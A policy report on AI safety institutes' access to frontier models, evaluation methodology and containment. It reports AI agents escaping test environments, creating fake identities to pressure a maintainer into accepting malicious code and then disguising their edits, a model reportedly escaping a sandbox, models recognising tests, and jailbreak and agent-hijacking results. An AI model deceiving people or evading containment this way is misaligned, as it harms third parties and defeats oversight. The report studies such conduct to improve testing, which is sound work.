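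The June order, Executive Order 14409, added a second route. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), security agencies build a classified test of how well models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models meet the threshold, and the government asks participating developers for early access to those models. The Federation objects that because the same director sets the standard, no qualified person outside the process can catch a mistake. It wants federally funded research and development centers, such as the Software Engineering Institute, to assess the standard.

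The scheme is also hard for outsiders to follow. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the White House completed the voluntary testing framework in August but had not published it by 10 September. The order rules out using the framework to create a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The administration kept to this voluntary approach when it announced a further order and an industry accord on 29 September. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reported that the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

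### Access under strain in Britain

The UK institute also depends on goodwill. It has no legal power to demand a model, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that granting that power would take legislation. In 2026, a government that is not a party to the British arrangements made this dependence a problem.

In the summer, the US Commerce Department banned exports of an earlier generation of Anthropic's Mythos because of concerns that users could bypass its safeguards, but later restored access. In July, *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

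At the start of September, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1, a model for cybersecurity and the life sciences, to American organisations only. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) called it the first Anthropic release to bypass the British testers. Anthropic wrote that it was working with the US government to extend access to foreign partners as quickly as possible. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that the British feared Washington would become the only reviewer of frontier models.

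On 22 September Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, counted this as the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model. Two days later Politico revealed that the reason was a request from the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director to let American agencies test new models first.

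A senior official told Politico that the United States wanted to secure its own systems before sharing the models with partners. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes the official as saying that this had been American policy "with every new frontier model". The policy makes some sense, because a model that finds unknown flaws in software is dangerous until someone repairs them, and every extra tester is a possible source of leaks. But it is unclear how consistently the White House applied it, since the UK institute tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in the same week that Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1. Either American agencies had already finished with Astra, or OpenAI had an exception, or the policy was newer than the official suggested.

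The White House dropped its request in October, after lobbying by the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. Cavanaugh and Camilleri say the interruption lasted 17 days, which is the time between Politico's report on 24 September and the Telegraph's report of the reversal on 11 October. The gap for Anthropic's models was at least five weeks, counting from the release of Mythos 5.1.

The access the institute regained also depends on developers choosing to share their models. *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that American developers can now do so with Britain without running afoul of the administration. Narayan was "very confident" that testing would continue, but *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026) reports the minister's warning that a country using someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed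 about the permanence of any outcome".

An earlier American decision was meant to prevent this kind of dispute. The Washington Times (2026) reported that companies opposed the 90-day period partly because it might stop them from sharing models with allied countries' testers. The companies got a 30-day period instead, but the White House still asked them to withhold models from an ally's testers.

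### What the European Union can demand

The European Commission does not have to rely on goodwill. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, mostly through its AI Office. The Act sets out a sequence of powers:

1. The Commission can require a developer to hand over documents and information, including the results of its own tests.
2. If that is not enough to judge whether the developer has complied, or if the Commission needs to investigate a large-scale risk to the EU, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself. It must first consult a board of the member states, and it can appoint independent experts.
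3. For such an evaluation the Commission can demand access to the model through a programming interface or other suitable technical means, including the source code. It has to give its reasons and a deadline.
4. Depending on the result, it can require the developer to reduce the risk, restrict the model's sale or withdraw it from the EU market.

The maximum fine also applies to a developer that refuses access or supplies misleading information. It is 3% of worldwide turnover, or €15 million for companies with a turnover below €500 million. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined up to €600 million. Before fining a developer, the Commission has to send it the preliminary findings and hear its reply. The developer can challenge the fine in the EU's Court of Justice.

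On paper, this is the strongest right of access any institute has, but the Act does not list reduced safeguards, written reasoning, further training or weights. The Commission's detailed rules, and eventually the courts, will determine how many of the five levels it can demand.

So far the Commission has publicly used only the first power. In the summer, AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of test environments. OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and Anthropic's attacked three outside organisations. In October the Commission asked both companies for more information, including whether the attacks had hit anyone based in the EU. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal investigations could open that month or in January. The Commission's spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently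 assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). There is no public sign that the Commission has compelled a developer to open a model to its testers.

The case may show the limits of the Commission's power. The Act exempts research, and both incidents happened during tests. Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that Bloomberg's sources think the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research, but that lawyers dispute that the Act reaches that far. If the lawyers are right, the Commission's power over a model begins roughly when the model goes on sale. It could then compel access to a released model but would still need the developer's consent to test an unreleased one, and British and American testers already get that consent without a law.

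### Testing without permission

Open-weight models give a laboratory all five levels of access without negotiation. The laboratory can read everything the model writes, train it further and examine its internal workings. Anyone else can do the same, and a competent attacker will remove the model's safeguards, so the realistic test is one with the safeguards removed.

All five of the US centre's publicly announced agreements are with American companies, so it can study Chinese models such as DeepSeek's mainly when their developers release them publicly. It still has to find the computers to run them, which is a serious expense for the largest models.

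The drawback is that a bad result comes after the weights are public, when it can warn defenders and buyers but cannot change the decision to release. Early access would therefore be more valuable for an open-weight model than for a closed one, whose developer can still add a filter after release. Such access is seldom available, but an institute that wants it should approach developers that publish some of their models and sell others, since these companies already work with testers on the closed ones.

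A laboratory that has never fine-tuned a model or studied its internals can also practice on an open-weight model before it asks a developer to trust it with one whose weights are secret.

### When the tester depends on the developer

A laboratory that relies on voluntary access has a reason not to annoy developers, even if they never threaten it. Staff who want to see the next model may soften a sentence or leave out a test likely to embarrass the company, perhaps without quite admitting it to themselves.

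No institute is publicly known to have lost access because it criticised a developer. The British institute has published unwelcome results about agents from OpenAI and Anthropic, and developers have continued to submit models. Anthropic's models stopped arriving in September because of American policy, not because of a hostile report.

This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a laboratory that censors itself for fear of punishment never provokes it. Detecting self-censorship would require comparing what the staff found with what they reported. A parliamentary committee or national auditor with the right security clearance could do this every year at little cost.

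Competition between testers adds to the pressure. Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that the UK institute faces growing competition from other public bodies and American non-profits. A developer that can choose its tester can avoid the strictest one, as it can with private auditors.

Legal backing is the most obvious remedy, but the EU's experience is too short to show whether it works. In four months, the Commission has publicly done no more than ask questions. A law also cannot make engineers explain their safeguards willingly, which is part of the case for keeping regulation separate. A law would not have settled the September dispute either. With one in place, Britain could have ordered Anthropic to hand over Mythos 5.1 while the White House was asking it not to, and Anthropic could have responded by keeping the model out of Britain.

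Governments can also refuse to buy from developers that don't accept testing. TechTarget suggests that businesses with US government contracts may be unofficially required to take part in the June order's scheme. This is still a prediction. It is plausible in the United States, where the government is a very large customer, but less so in a country whose whole civil service might buy less AI than one big bank. A government also has to be willing to go without a model, which becomes harder once its departments rely on it.

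The best-supported reply is that developers get something useful in return. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the UK institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release. A developer would much rather learn about these from a discreet public tester than from a criminal, which probably explains why companies have cooperated for three years without being legally required to. But the incentive is weaker when a fix would delay a release, and it did not help the institute in September, when someone other than the developer objected.

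Publishing the terms of access is the easiest remedy and has hardly been tried. If developers publicly agreed to give the institute every major model at least 30 days before release, any developer that withheld one would have to explain why. The Mythos 5.1 case hints at how this could work. The Financial Times reported the missing test in early September, and access resumed about a month later. However, Narayan was lobbying in private during that time, so it is hard to say how much the publicity contributed. The Federation of American Scientists wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners under the American order. If these covered allied institutes, the UK institute could show that it met them instead of having a minister lobby for access each time.

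A country too small for either purchasing power or a credible law should at least insist on published terms.

### Terms to settle in an agreement

An institute should agree on the following points in writing before it receives its first model. These suggestions go well beyond what the American announcements have made public.

- Models covered. The list should include minor versions, models for selected customers and, if possible, models that the developer uses only internally. Mythos 5.1 was both a minor version and a restricted release.
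- Level of access. The agreement should name the level for each kind of test, and who decides when the laboratory asks for more.
- Time. It needs a minimum number of days, a definition of "release" and a second, shorter test of the final version.
- Test questions. The developer should delete them after an agreed period, limit which employees can read them and never train a model on them.
- Practical support. Both sides should know how many requests the laboratory may send, who pays for the computing and which engineer will answer when something breaks.
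- Security. The agreement should specify who may use the model and on which computers, and how quickly each side must report a leak or an accident.
- Sharing. Developers will want to know whether other agencies, regulators or foreign institutes can see the results.
- Publication. The right to publish findings, including unfavourable ones, belongs in the agreement from the start.
- Requests from other governments. If a government asks the developer to withhold a model, the developer should tell the institute within a few days, as far as the law allows, and estimate when access will resume.
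- Ending the agreement. Either side should have to give several months' notice, and the institute should keep its results and remain free to announce that its access has ended.

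## Running an evaluation safely, from threat to result

After a developer hands over a model, the laboratory has to turn a general worry into a measurement, and the measurement into a judgement that officials can use. The work has nine steps, and a mistake in an early step usually spoils the later ones. The International Network finished its first guidance on good practice in July 2026, but its members were still raising open questions about how to evaluate agents, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The UK institute calls itself AISI, and the US centre was called CAISI during the evaluations described below.

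### The threat model and the task

A threat model is a statement of who or what could cause which harm with a model, and by what steps. The main choice is how specific to make it. Suppose a laboratory worries that a small criminal gang with basic computer skills and $5,000 could use a new model to take over a regional hospital's network and lock its patient records. Gangs can buy stolen passwords, so the laboratory assumes the attackers can already log in as an ordinary employee, and tests only the steps that follow. If it had written only "cyber risk", its staff would probably have run whichever hacking test they had ready, and nobody could have told what the score meant for hospitals.

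The laboratory also has to decide whether to measure what the model can do or what it tends to do. A developer's guide, Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026), uses "safety eval" for tests of a model's tendency to cause or contribute to harm. That includes harm nobody intends, such as a wrong answer about a medicine's dose. In the hospital example the gang gives the orders, so the laboratory needs a test of ability. If the laboratory worried about agents that hack on their own initiative, it would instead give the model an innocent task and an opportunity to misbehave.

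The laboratory weighs short exercises, which software can mark quickly, against long ones that resemble the threat. Short exercises measure separate skills precisely, but the gang would need to use all of them in the right order. The laboratory therefore builds a cyber range, a simulated network for practising attacks, with 12 machines like those in a hospital.

A badly chosen task measures something other than the intended ability. The UK institute built a range called Cooling Tower around attacks on industrial equipment. When it tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, the model got stuck in the range's ordinary office computers. The institute warned in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* that this failure did not necessarily mean the model was bad at attacking industrial equipment. Someone should also solve each task by the intended route before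 the model tries it, because failure at an impossible task is not evidence that the model lacks the ability being tested.

### The human baseline

A baseline shows how well people do at the same task, and the main choice is whom to test. The invented laboratory recruits 20 novices with basic computer skills and gives each two days and an internet connection, but no AI. One novice succeeds, compared with seven of eight professional security testers. The model will later succeed in 18% of its attempts, which looks weak next to the professionals' 88% but dangerous next to the novices' 5%. The novices are the better comparison because the threat model concerns a gang with basic skills.

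Even this comparison is uncertain, because one success among 20 people is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 1% to 24%. The laboratory needs to test more novices before it can claim that the model outperforms them. Giving half of the novices access to the model, as the UK institute did in its virus study, would match the threat more closely, because a gang would help the model when it got stuck.

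Recruiting people is slow and expensive, so laboratories often estimate how long an expert would need for a task. Errors in these estimates can distort the trends calculated from them. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reported that the UK institute estimated in November 2025 that cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 had revised this to 4.7 months, which raises annual growth from almost threefold to almost sixfold. These figures are based on time horizons, the length of task a model can complete, measured in human working time. If the institute had overestimated the time people need for its longest tasks, progress would look faster than it was.

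### Drawing out the model's full ability

Elicitation is the effort to draw out a model's full ability. In ten practice attempts, the invented model never gets past the third machine. The engineers find in the logs that one of its tools cuts off long outputs, so a password the tool has found never reaches the model. They repair the tool, rewrite the instructions and double the computing budget. Without this work, the laboratory would have reported that the model was harmless.

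Small details of a test can change a model's score. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), an evaluation of a Chinese open-weight model, the US centre used the developer's own instructions for mathematics problems, which told the model to give an explanation, a short answer and its confidence. The model's scores were 5–10% lower without these instructions.

The main choice is how much effort to spend, which should roughly match what the attackers in the threat model could afford. A gang with $5,000 justifies a smaller budget than a foreign intelligence service. When the UK institute tested Mythos Preview on its ranges, it allowed 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. The model was still improving at that limit, so its score is a lower bound on what it can do.

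Engineers can also make a model look better than it is by adjusting its tools and instructions until it solves one network. The invented laboratory avoids this by practising on one version of the hospital network and running the real test on five new ones. When the US centre measures how easily attackers can hijack an agent, it similarly uses one set of cases to choose the most effective attack and another to measure that attack's success.

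### Models that recognise a test

Elicitation becomes harder if a model notices it is being tested, because it may then behave better than usual or hide an ability. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reported that Chinese models had gone from almost never recognising a test to nearly matching American ones within a few months. DeepSeek's V4 Pro, for example, noted in its reasoning that a scenario was probably fictional.

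Suppose a model misbehaves in 7 of 100 runs. In 60 of the 100 runs, its written reasoning mentions a test, and it misbehaves once. In the other 40, it misbehaves six times. The 15% rate in those 40 runs may be a better guide to ordinary use than the overall 7%. That estimate is still uncertain, because a model can suspect a test without writing it down, and the 40 runs may differ from the rest in other ways.

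A laboratory can make its scenarios more realistic, vary the clues that reveal a test, and compare the results with the model's behaviour in real use. It should also report how often the model mentioned being tested. Otherwise readers may assume that a model that behaves well under observation behaves well in general.

### Repeated runs and grading

The laboratory should fix the number of attempts before it sees any results. If it kept testing until the first success and then divided one by the number of attempts, it would report 38% on average for a model whose true success rate was 18%. The hypothetical laboratory decides on 50 attempts, ten on each of the five new versions of the network.

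The laboratory then grades the attempts, and the main choice is who or what decides whether each one succeeded. A program is fast and consistent but can count the wrong thing as a success. Here it counts 11 successes. A person who reads the logs finds that in two of those 11 attempts, the model used a password that an engineer had left in a test file by mistake. The laboratory had decided beforehand to count such shortcuts as failures, so nine successes remain.

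Laboratories often use another model to grade written answers. This method can handle thousands of answers, but the scores reflect only what the grader checked. The US centre's benchmark on sensitive biology measures whether a model complies and how much detail it gives, "not accuracy", so a long, confident and wrong answer can get a high score. The benchmark is useful for measuring refusals, but an official might easily misread a high score as evidence that the model's instructions would work.

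### Uncertainty and the 86% figure

Nine successes in 50 attempts is 18%, but the laboratory would probably get a slightly different number if it ran the test again. A 95% confidence interval gives a range for the true success rate. The method used to calculate it should capture the true rate in about 95 of 100 such experiments. The Wilson interval is a good method for small samples and low rates. With p as the observed rate, n as the number of attempts and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its limits are:

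(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For p = 0.18 and n = 50, this gives an interval of about 10% to 31%. With 200 attempts and the same success rate, the interval would be roughly half as wide, from 13% to 24%.

The gang can also try more than once. If each attempt has an 18% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is 1 − 0.82¹⁰, or about 86%. Since the true success rate could be anywhere from 10% to 31%, that chance could be anywhere from about 64% to 97%.

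| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| How often did the model succeed in this test? | In 18% of attempts |
| What could its true success rate be? | About 10% to 31% |
| How likely is at least one success in ten attempts? | About 86%, if they are independent |
| How uncertain is that 86%? | It could be about 64% to 97% |

The hospital's security team needs the 18% figure if the first failed attack would trigger an alarm and lock the gang out. If the gang can keep trying unnoticed, the 86% figure matters more. An official needs both figures to judge the danger well.

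Independence is the weakest assumption in this calculation. If all nine successes came from the same version of the network, the model solved that version in nine of ten attempts and the other four in none of 40. A gang that attacked one randomly chosen version ten times would then have about a 20% chance of success, because it would almost certainly get into the weak version and almost certainly fail against the others. The average success rate would still be 18%, but the 86% estimate would be far too high. The laboratory should therefore publish the results for each version as well as the total.

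### Comparison and the written judgement

To compare models, the laboratory has to choose the right ones and give them the same tools, budget and tasks. Suppose that last year's model solved the hospital network in 4 of 50 attempts, or 8%. The new model's rate was ten percentage points higher, at 18%, but the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −4 to +24 points. The laboratory cannot rule out that the old model is just as good, so it would be premature to announce that the danger has more than doubled.

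A comparison can also fail because the test has changed. When CAISI evaluated the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, it had altered its question set, so readers could not compare the scores directly with those it had published two months earlier.

The last step is to write a judgement, and the main choice is how far to go beyond the measurements. For the invented case, the laboratory could write: "With safeguards removed and $5,000 of computing, the model can take over a small, undefended hospital network without human help. It succeeded in 9 of 50 attempts. We do not know whether it could do so against an active security team, and we cannot yet tell whether it is better than last year's model." Writing only that the model "can hack hospitals" would claim more than the laboratory had tested, while giving only the numbers would leave a minister to guess what they meant.

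The judgement should also cover safeguards, which need to be tested separately, on the version that customers use, to find out how much help the public could get. The US centre found that GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests about hacking, but none of ten tasks that asked it to write attack software without an openly malicious purpose. A laboratory that had run only the openly malicious requests would have overestimated the safeguards. Even good results would have given limited reassurance, because users can remove the safeguards of an open-weight model.

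### Britain's test of Claude Mythos Preview

The UK institute tested Mythos Preview on two long attacks and on short capture-the-flag challenges at four levels of difficulty. No model could complete the hardest level before April 2025. Mythos Preview succeeded at that level 73% of the time, averaged over five runs with up to 50 million tokens each.

The institute's main long exercise was "The Last Ones", the 32-step attack on a simulated company network mentioned earlier. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, in 3 of 10 attempts. It finished 22 steps on average, against 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

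The range made the attack easier than a real one. Its designers had planted an attack route, the testers gave the model access to the network, nobody defended the network, and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded only that the model could attack at least small, weakly defended company networks once it had access. AISI said it could not tell whether well-defended networks were at risk.

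In May the institute tested a newer version, which completed "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). Chance alone could easily explain the rise from three successes to six on "The Last Ones". The Cooling Tower result is better evidence of progress, because no model had completed that range before.

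With only ten attempts, the average number of steps completed is often more informative than the number of complete successes, because failed attempts also count toward the average. In July, the two institutes tested the Chinese model Kimi K3 on the same range. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports one complete success in ten attempts, which is statistically hard to distinguish from the three that Mythos Preview achieved in April. But Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models averaged 28.5.

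On a separate set of 41 browser vulnerabilities, Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious kind of attack, which the best models managed on an average of 20. Because the institutes estimated Kimi K3's overall cyber ability from this one benchmark, they gave the estimate a wider margin of error than those for other models.

Outsiders disputed how exceptional Mythos Preview was. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence, noted the sceptics' point that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 performed about as well as Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks. That is a reason not to treat one developer's model as uniquely dangerous, but it doesn't make either model safer.

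The institute has since built harder ranges with the National Cyber Security Centre. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) describes a network with stronger security and no planted attack route. The two models in the title, both from OpenAI, took over the network in every completed run, while OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results do not show what customers can do with the models.

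Zero Energy addresses one of the main objections to the April test because the models had to find their own way in. But it became too easy for the best models almost as soon as the institute published its results, and a range that a model solves every time cannot measure further improvement. Institutes therefore have to budget for a steady supply of new tests.

### The American comparisons of DeepSeek

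In its evaluation of September 2025, the US centre, CAISI, compared three Chinese models, all from DeepSeek, with four American models from OpenAI and Anthropic on 19 benchmarks, some public and some private. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reports that CAISI ran DeepSeek's models on its own computers instead of using the company's service. The results therefore do not cover any filters that the company adds to that service.

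The best American model outperformed the best DeepSeek model on almost every benchmark, and solved over 20% more tasks in software engineering and cybersecurity. The differences in security were larger. When testers used a common technique for getting around safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents based on it were also, on average, 12 times more likely than the American models to follow malicious instructions planted by an attacker. The centre's announcement gave only this ratio, so a buyer could not tell from it whether the rates were, say, 12% and 1% or 60% and 5%.

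The claim that DeepSeek's models cost more to use is less solid. It rests on one American model that cost 35% less on average for similar performance, and a different model could have changed the result. Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns* reported that the researchers also cautioned that their findings were preliminary and applied only to the areas they had tested. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, was less cautious, announcing that "American AI dominates" and calling reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". The tests support a warning about three models, but they cannot show that foreign AI in general is dangerous.

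CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, published in May 2026, had a better design. CAISI chose the nine benchmarks before it saw the results, so it could not pick the ones that made DeepSeek look bad. Two of the benchmarks used non-public questions. To check its set-up, CAISI reproduced a score that DeepSeek had published.

DeepSeek V4 scored nearly as well as Claude Opus 4.6 on a public science benchmark, 90% to 91%, but well below it on the centre's own private software test, 44% to 60%. DeepSeek said its model was about as good as American models released two months earlier, while the centre put the gap at about eight months. DeepSeek may have trained on material similar to the public questions or reported the benchmarks that suited it, but the figures do not show which.

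To combine the benchmarks, the centre borrowed item response theory from school examinations. The method gives each model an ability level and each task a difficulty level, and the chance of success depends only on the gap between them:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

The centre then converts the abilities to a scale on which a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 scored 800. This 460-point lead means about 14 times the odds, so GPT-5.5 should solve about 93% of the tasks that DeepSeek V4 solves half the time. The smaller GPT-5.4 mini scored 749, but its 51-point gap to DeepSeek V4 is about the size of the margin of error, so the two were roughly equal.

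The result depends on which abilities the centre counts and how it weights them. The centre gave equal weight to cybersecurity, software engineering, science, mathematics and abstract reasoning, so a government that cares mostly about hacking might need a different figure. The July assessment of GLM-5.2 included a separate figure for cyber ability. The model's general ability was similar to that of an American model released about six months earlier, but its cyber ability matched that of one released about four months earlier.

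The new evaluation also reversed the earlier finding on cost. DeepSeek V4 was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. The centre published this result even though it was awkward for the secretary's message, which is a good sign of the testers' independence at that point.

The centre also tried to hijack agents based on GLM-5.2, using 31 publicly known attacks and its own search program. None of the public attacks worked. The model resisted the search program better than other open-weight models but less well than the American closed ones.

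### The accident of July 2026

The UK institute's most serious known failure was in containment. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the institute was comparing a new cyber range with an existing one, using seven models in 122 runs. It had given the agents access to the open internet so they could download tools, and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. The test ran inside virtual machines that isolated the agents from the institute's other systems.

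In ten of the runs, agents took 19 actions that went beyond the task. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in a single run. In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source software project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several false identities and used them to press a maintainer to accept the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. A maintainer refused the change.

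Another agent left public messages offering to collaborate, with instructions for using accounts it had created, and later agents found and used them. Mythos 5 went beyond its task in 9 of 43 runs (21%). These runs were not independent, because some agents built on the work of others, so an ordinary confidence interval around the 21% would be misleading.

The actions began on 25 July. On the morning of 28 July, the institute's general security monitoring detected data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that disguises the origin of internet traffic. Staff began reading the agent's logs within minutes and found the malicious code. Within an hour of the alert, they had stopped all the runs, isolated the machines and blocked internal access to the most capable models. They then searched the logs of all 122 runs, partly with software and partly by hand, and notified the affected parties,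 including GitHub, which hosted the project. They found no evidence of real-world harm.

Several things had gone wrong. In some runs, a set-up mistake led the agents to believe that the task could not be solved within the rules. But agents also broke out of the task in runs where they had the instructions they needed, so the mistake cannot explain everything. The law firm Pinsent Masons pointed out in its summary of the technical report that nobody had told the agents what they were forbidden to do on the internet. The institute had accepted the risk of open internet access when models were weaker, and it acknowledged that it did not revisit the decision quickly enough as they improved.

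AISI could not determine when the agents knew they were dealing with real people and when they thought they were in a fictional exercise. If they believed it was fiction, recognising a test may have made their behaviour worse, because they would have seen no reason to avoid harming anyone.

Later models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reported in October that Anthropic and the institute disagreed about whether training had improved or the newer models had detected that they were being tested. Only improved training would benefit ordinary users.

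The institute paused its riskiest cyber tests and promised to limit internet access, monitor tests as they ran and redesign its evaluations. By 1 October it had made these changes with help from the National Cyber Security Centre and could resume most of its testing, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

### Limits on outside access

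The accident suggests several precautions for other laboratories, and the most important is to limit what an agent can reach. The UK institute gave agents internet access mainly so that they could fetch tools. A laboratory can usually copy those tools to its own servers beforehand and block everything else. If a test needs an outside website, a named official should approve access to that site alone. The institute now requires staff to justify internet access for each test. It already had fine-grained controls in its other evaluations.

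Tight limits make a test less realistic because a real attacker can use the whole internet. A laboratory that blocks internet access may underestimate what a model can do. It can reduce this error by putting copies of useful websites and some simulated people inside the test network. This takes work, but it avoids involving strangers in the experiment.

Evaluators also need to check the names they invent. Irregular, a private evaluator, reports in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that it gave a fictional business in one of its tests a name that turned out to match a real internet domain. In such a test, an agent with internet access can attack a real organisation while following its instructions correctly.

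The barrier around the test machine also needs regular checks. The UK institute's agents did not try to break out. But in August, the American security firm Frontier Security said that Kimi K3 had escaped from a sandbox from the institute, according to The Straits Times' *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns* (2026). The model did not try to attack other organisations. The institute had not commented on the firm's claim when the article appeared. A careful laboratory should still add a second barrier in case an agent gets through the first.

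### Live monitoring and a stop rule

General security monitoring caught the July accident only because an agent used an unusual network. If the agent had used an ordinary connection, the runs might have continued for longer. A laboratory should therefore monitor the agents' commands as well as its network traffic. Software can compare each command with the limits of the task, block the clearest violations and pass doubtful cases to a person on duty. A test should run over a weekend only if someone is on duty throughout.

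A stop rule lists the events that end a test, and the laboratory should write it before the test begins. In the hospital example, an attempt to contact any address outside the simulated network could stop that run, and a successful contact could stop all runs. The person on duty should be able to stop a run without asking the team that wants the results. *Securing AI testing environments*, Australian government guidance from November 2026, advises organisations to practise emergency shutdowns and give agents short-lived credentials that staff can quickly revoke. It also warns against relying only on written instructions or a model's built-in safeguards. The UK institute should have told its agents what was off limits, but a laboratory still needs controls that work when an agent ignores its instructions.

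A laboratory should include stopped runs in its results. Suppose the invented laboratory had stopped five of its 50 runs, and nine of the other 45 had succeeded. The success rate would be 20% if the stopped runs were left out, 18% if they were counted as failures, and 28% if they were counted as successes. The laboratory should publish the number of stopped runs and the range from 18% to 28%, especially since agents that break the rules may be the most capable.

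### Independent review

The people who design a test want it to run, so they should not be the only ones to judge whether it is safe. Before a high-risk test, someone outside the team should check the model's access, the monitoring and the rule for stopping the test, and confirm that the task can be solved within the rules. The team should get a new review when a much stronger model arrives. Under this requirement, the UK institute would have had to reconsider open internet access before July.

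After an accident, an outsider should examine the full logs. The institute said in August that it intended METR to carry out an independent review, though the two were still working out its scope. METR knows the subject well, but it also tests frontier models itself. AISI described its own internet and filter settings as common practice among evaluators, so a reviewer from the same field might share the assumptions that led to the accident. Adding a security specialist from another industry, such as banking or aviation, could help.

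### Protecting test material and model weights

A laboratory also has to protect its systems from intruders. Its private test questions stop being useful if they reach a developer's training data, and its answers about weapons could directly help an attacker. It may hold passwords for unreleased models with their safeguards removed.

METR has had two near misses. *Update on Security at METR* (METR, 2026) reports that in March 2026 attackers stole a digital key to public models and used up a substantial amount of credit. In May attackers probed METR's systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive. The March theft would have been far worse if the key had given access to an unreleased model without safeguards, so keys to such models should work only from the laboratory's own machines, expire quickly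 and have a low spending limit.

The most dangerous questions and answers should stay on separate computers without an internet connection, accessible only to the few people who need them. Published examples can come from a harmless set of similar questions. Logs need the same protection as the questions, because a transcript of a successful test may contain a working attack or a weapons recipe.

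Model weights require the strictest security, since a thief could copy them and use the model indefinitely. The laboratory should keep them on isolated machines that no single employee can export files from, and delete them when the agreed work ends. A small institute that cannot afford this should leave the weights with the developer and run its tests through the developer's servers.

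## Reporting the findings and getting them acted on

Once the hypothetical laboratory has written its judgement on the hospital network, it has to decide who will read it. The developer needs the logs to repair a flaw, and a minister needs a one-page summary of how serious the danger is. Hospitals want to know what to defend against, and the public can fairly expect to know whether anyone has dealt with the problem. The laboratory needs to write separate documents for these readers, because the details that help defenders most would also help criminals.

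### Who learns of a finding, and in what order

An institute should usually report a finding to the developer first, since only the developer can retrain a closed model or change its filters. If the finding is serious, the institute should tell security agencies the same day, so that they can warn hospitals while the developer works on a repair. It should also tell ministers early, before a journalist asks them about it, and tell the public last.

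Many people who find flaws in ordinary software give the manufacturer 90 days and then publish, whether or not a repair is ready, so that the manufacturer cannot keep the flaw secret by doing nothing. For AI, 90 days is long, because the developer may have replaced the model by then. A laboratory could set a 30-day deadline for most flaws and allow more time when a repair requires new training.

| Recipient | When | What the laboratory sends | What it holds back |
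|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | At once | Logs, method of attack, version tested | Classified questions and answers |
| Security agencies | At once, if the finding is serious | Whatever they need to defend networks | Trade secrets that don't bear on the danger |
| Ministers | The same day, if serious; otherwise in regular briefings | A short judgement with its uncertainty | Most technical detail |
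| Regulator | When a law or agreement provides for it | The conclusion and the evidence for it | Informal talks with the developer |
| Public | After a repair or a fixed deadline | Methods, success rates, whether the repair worked | Working attacks and private test questions |

The developer should have a chance to correct factual errors before publication, but not to veto the conclusions. Many of the details in the last column need to stay secret only temporarily. The laboratory can usually describe an attack once a fix is in place, but correct answers about nerve agents stay dangerous indefinitely.

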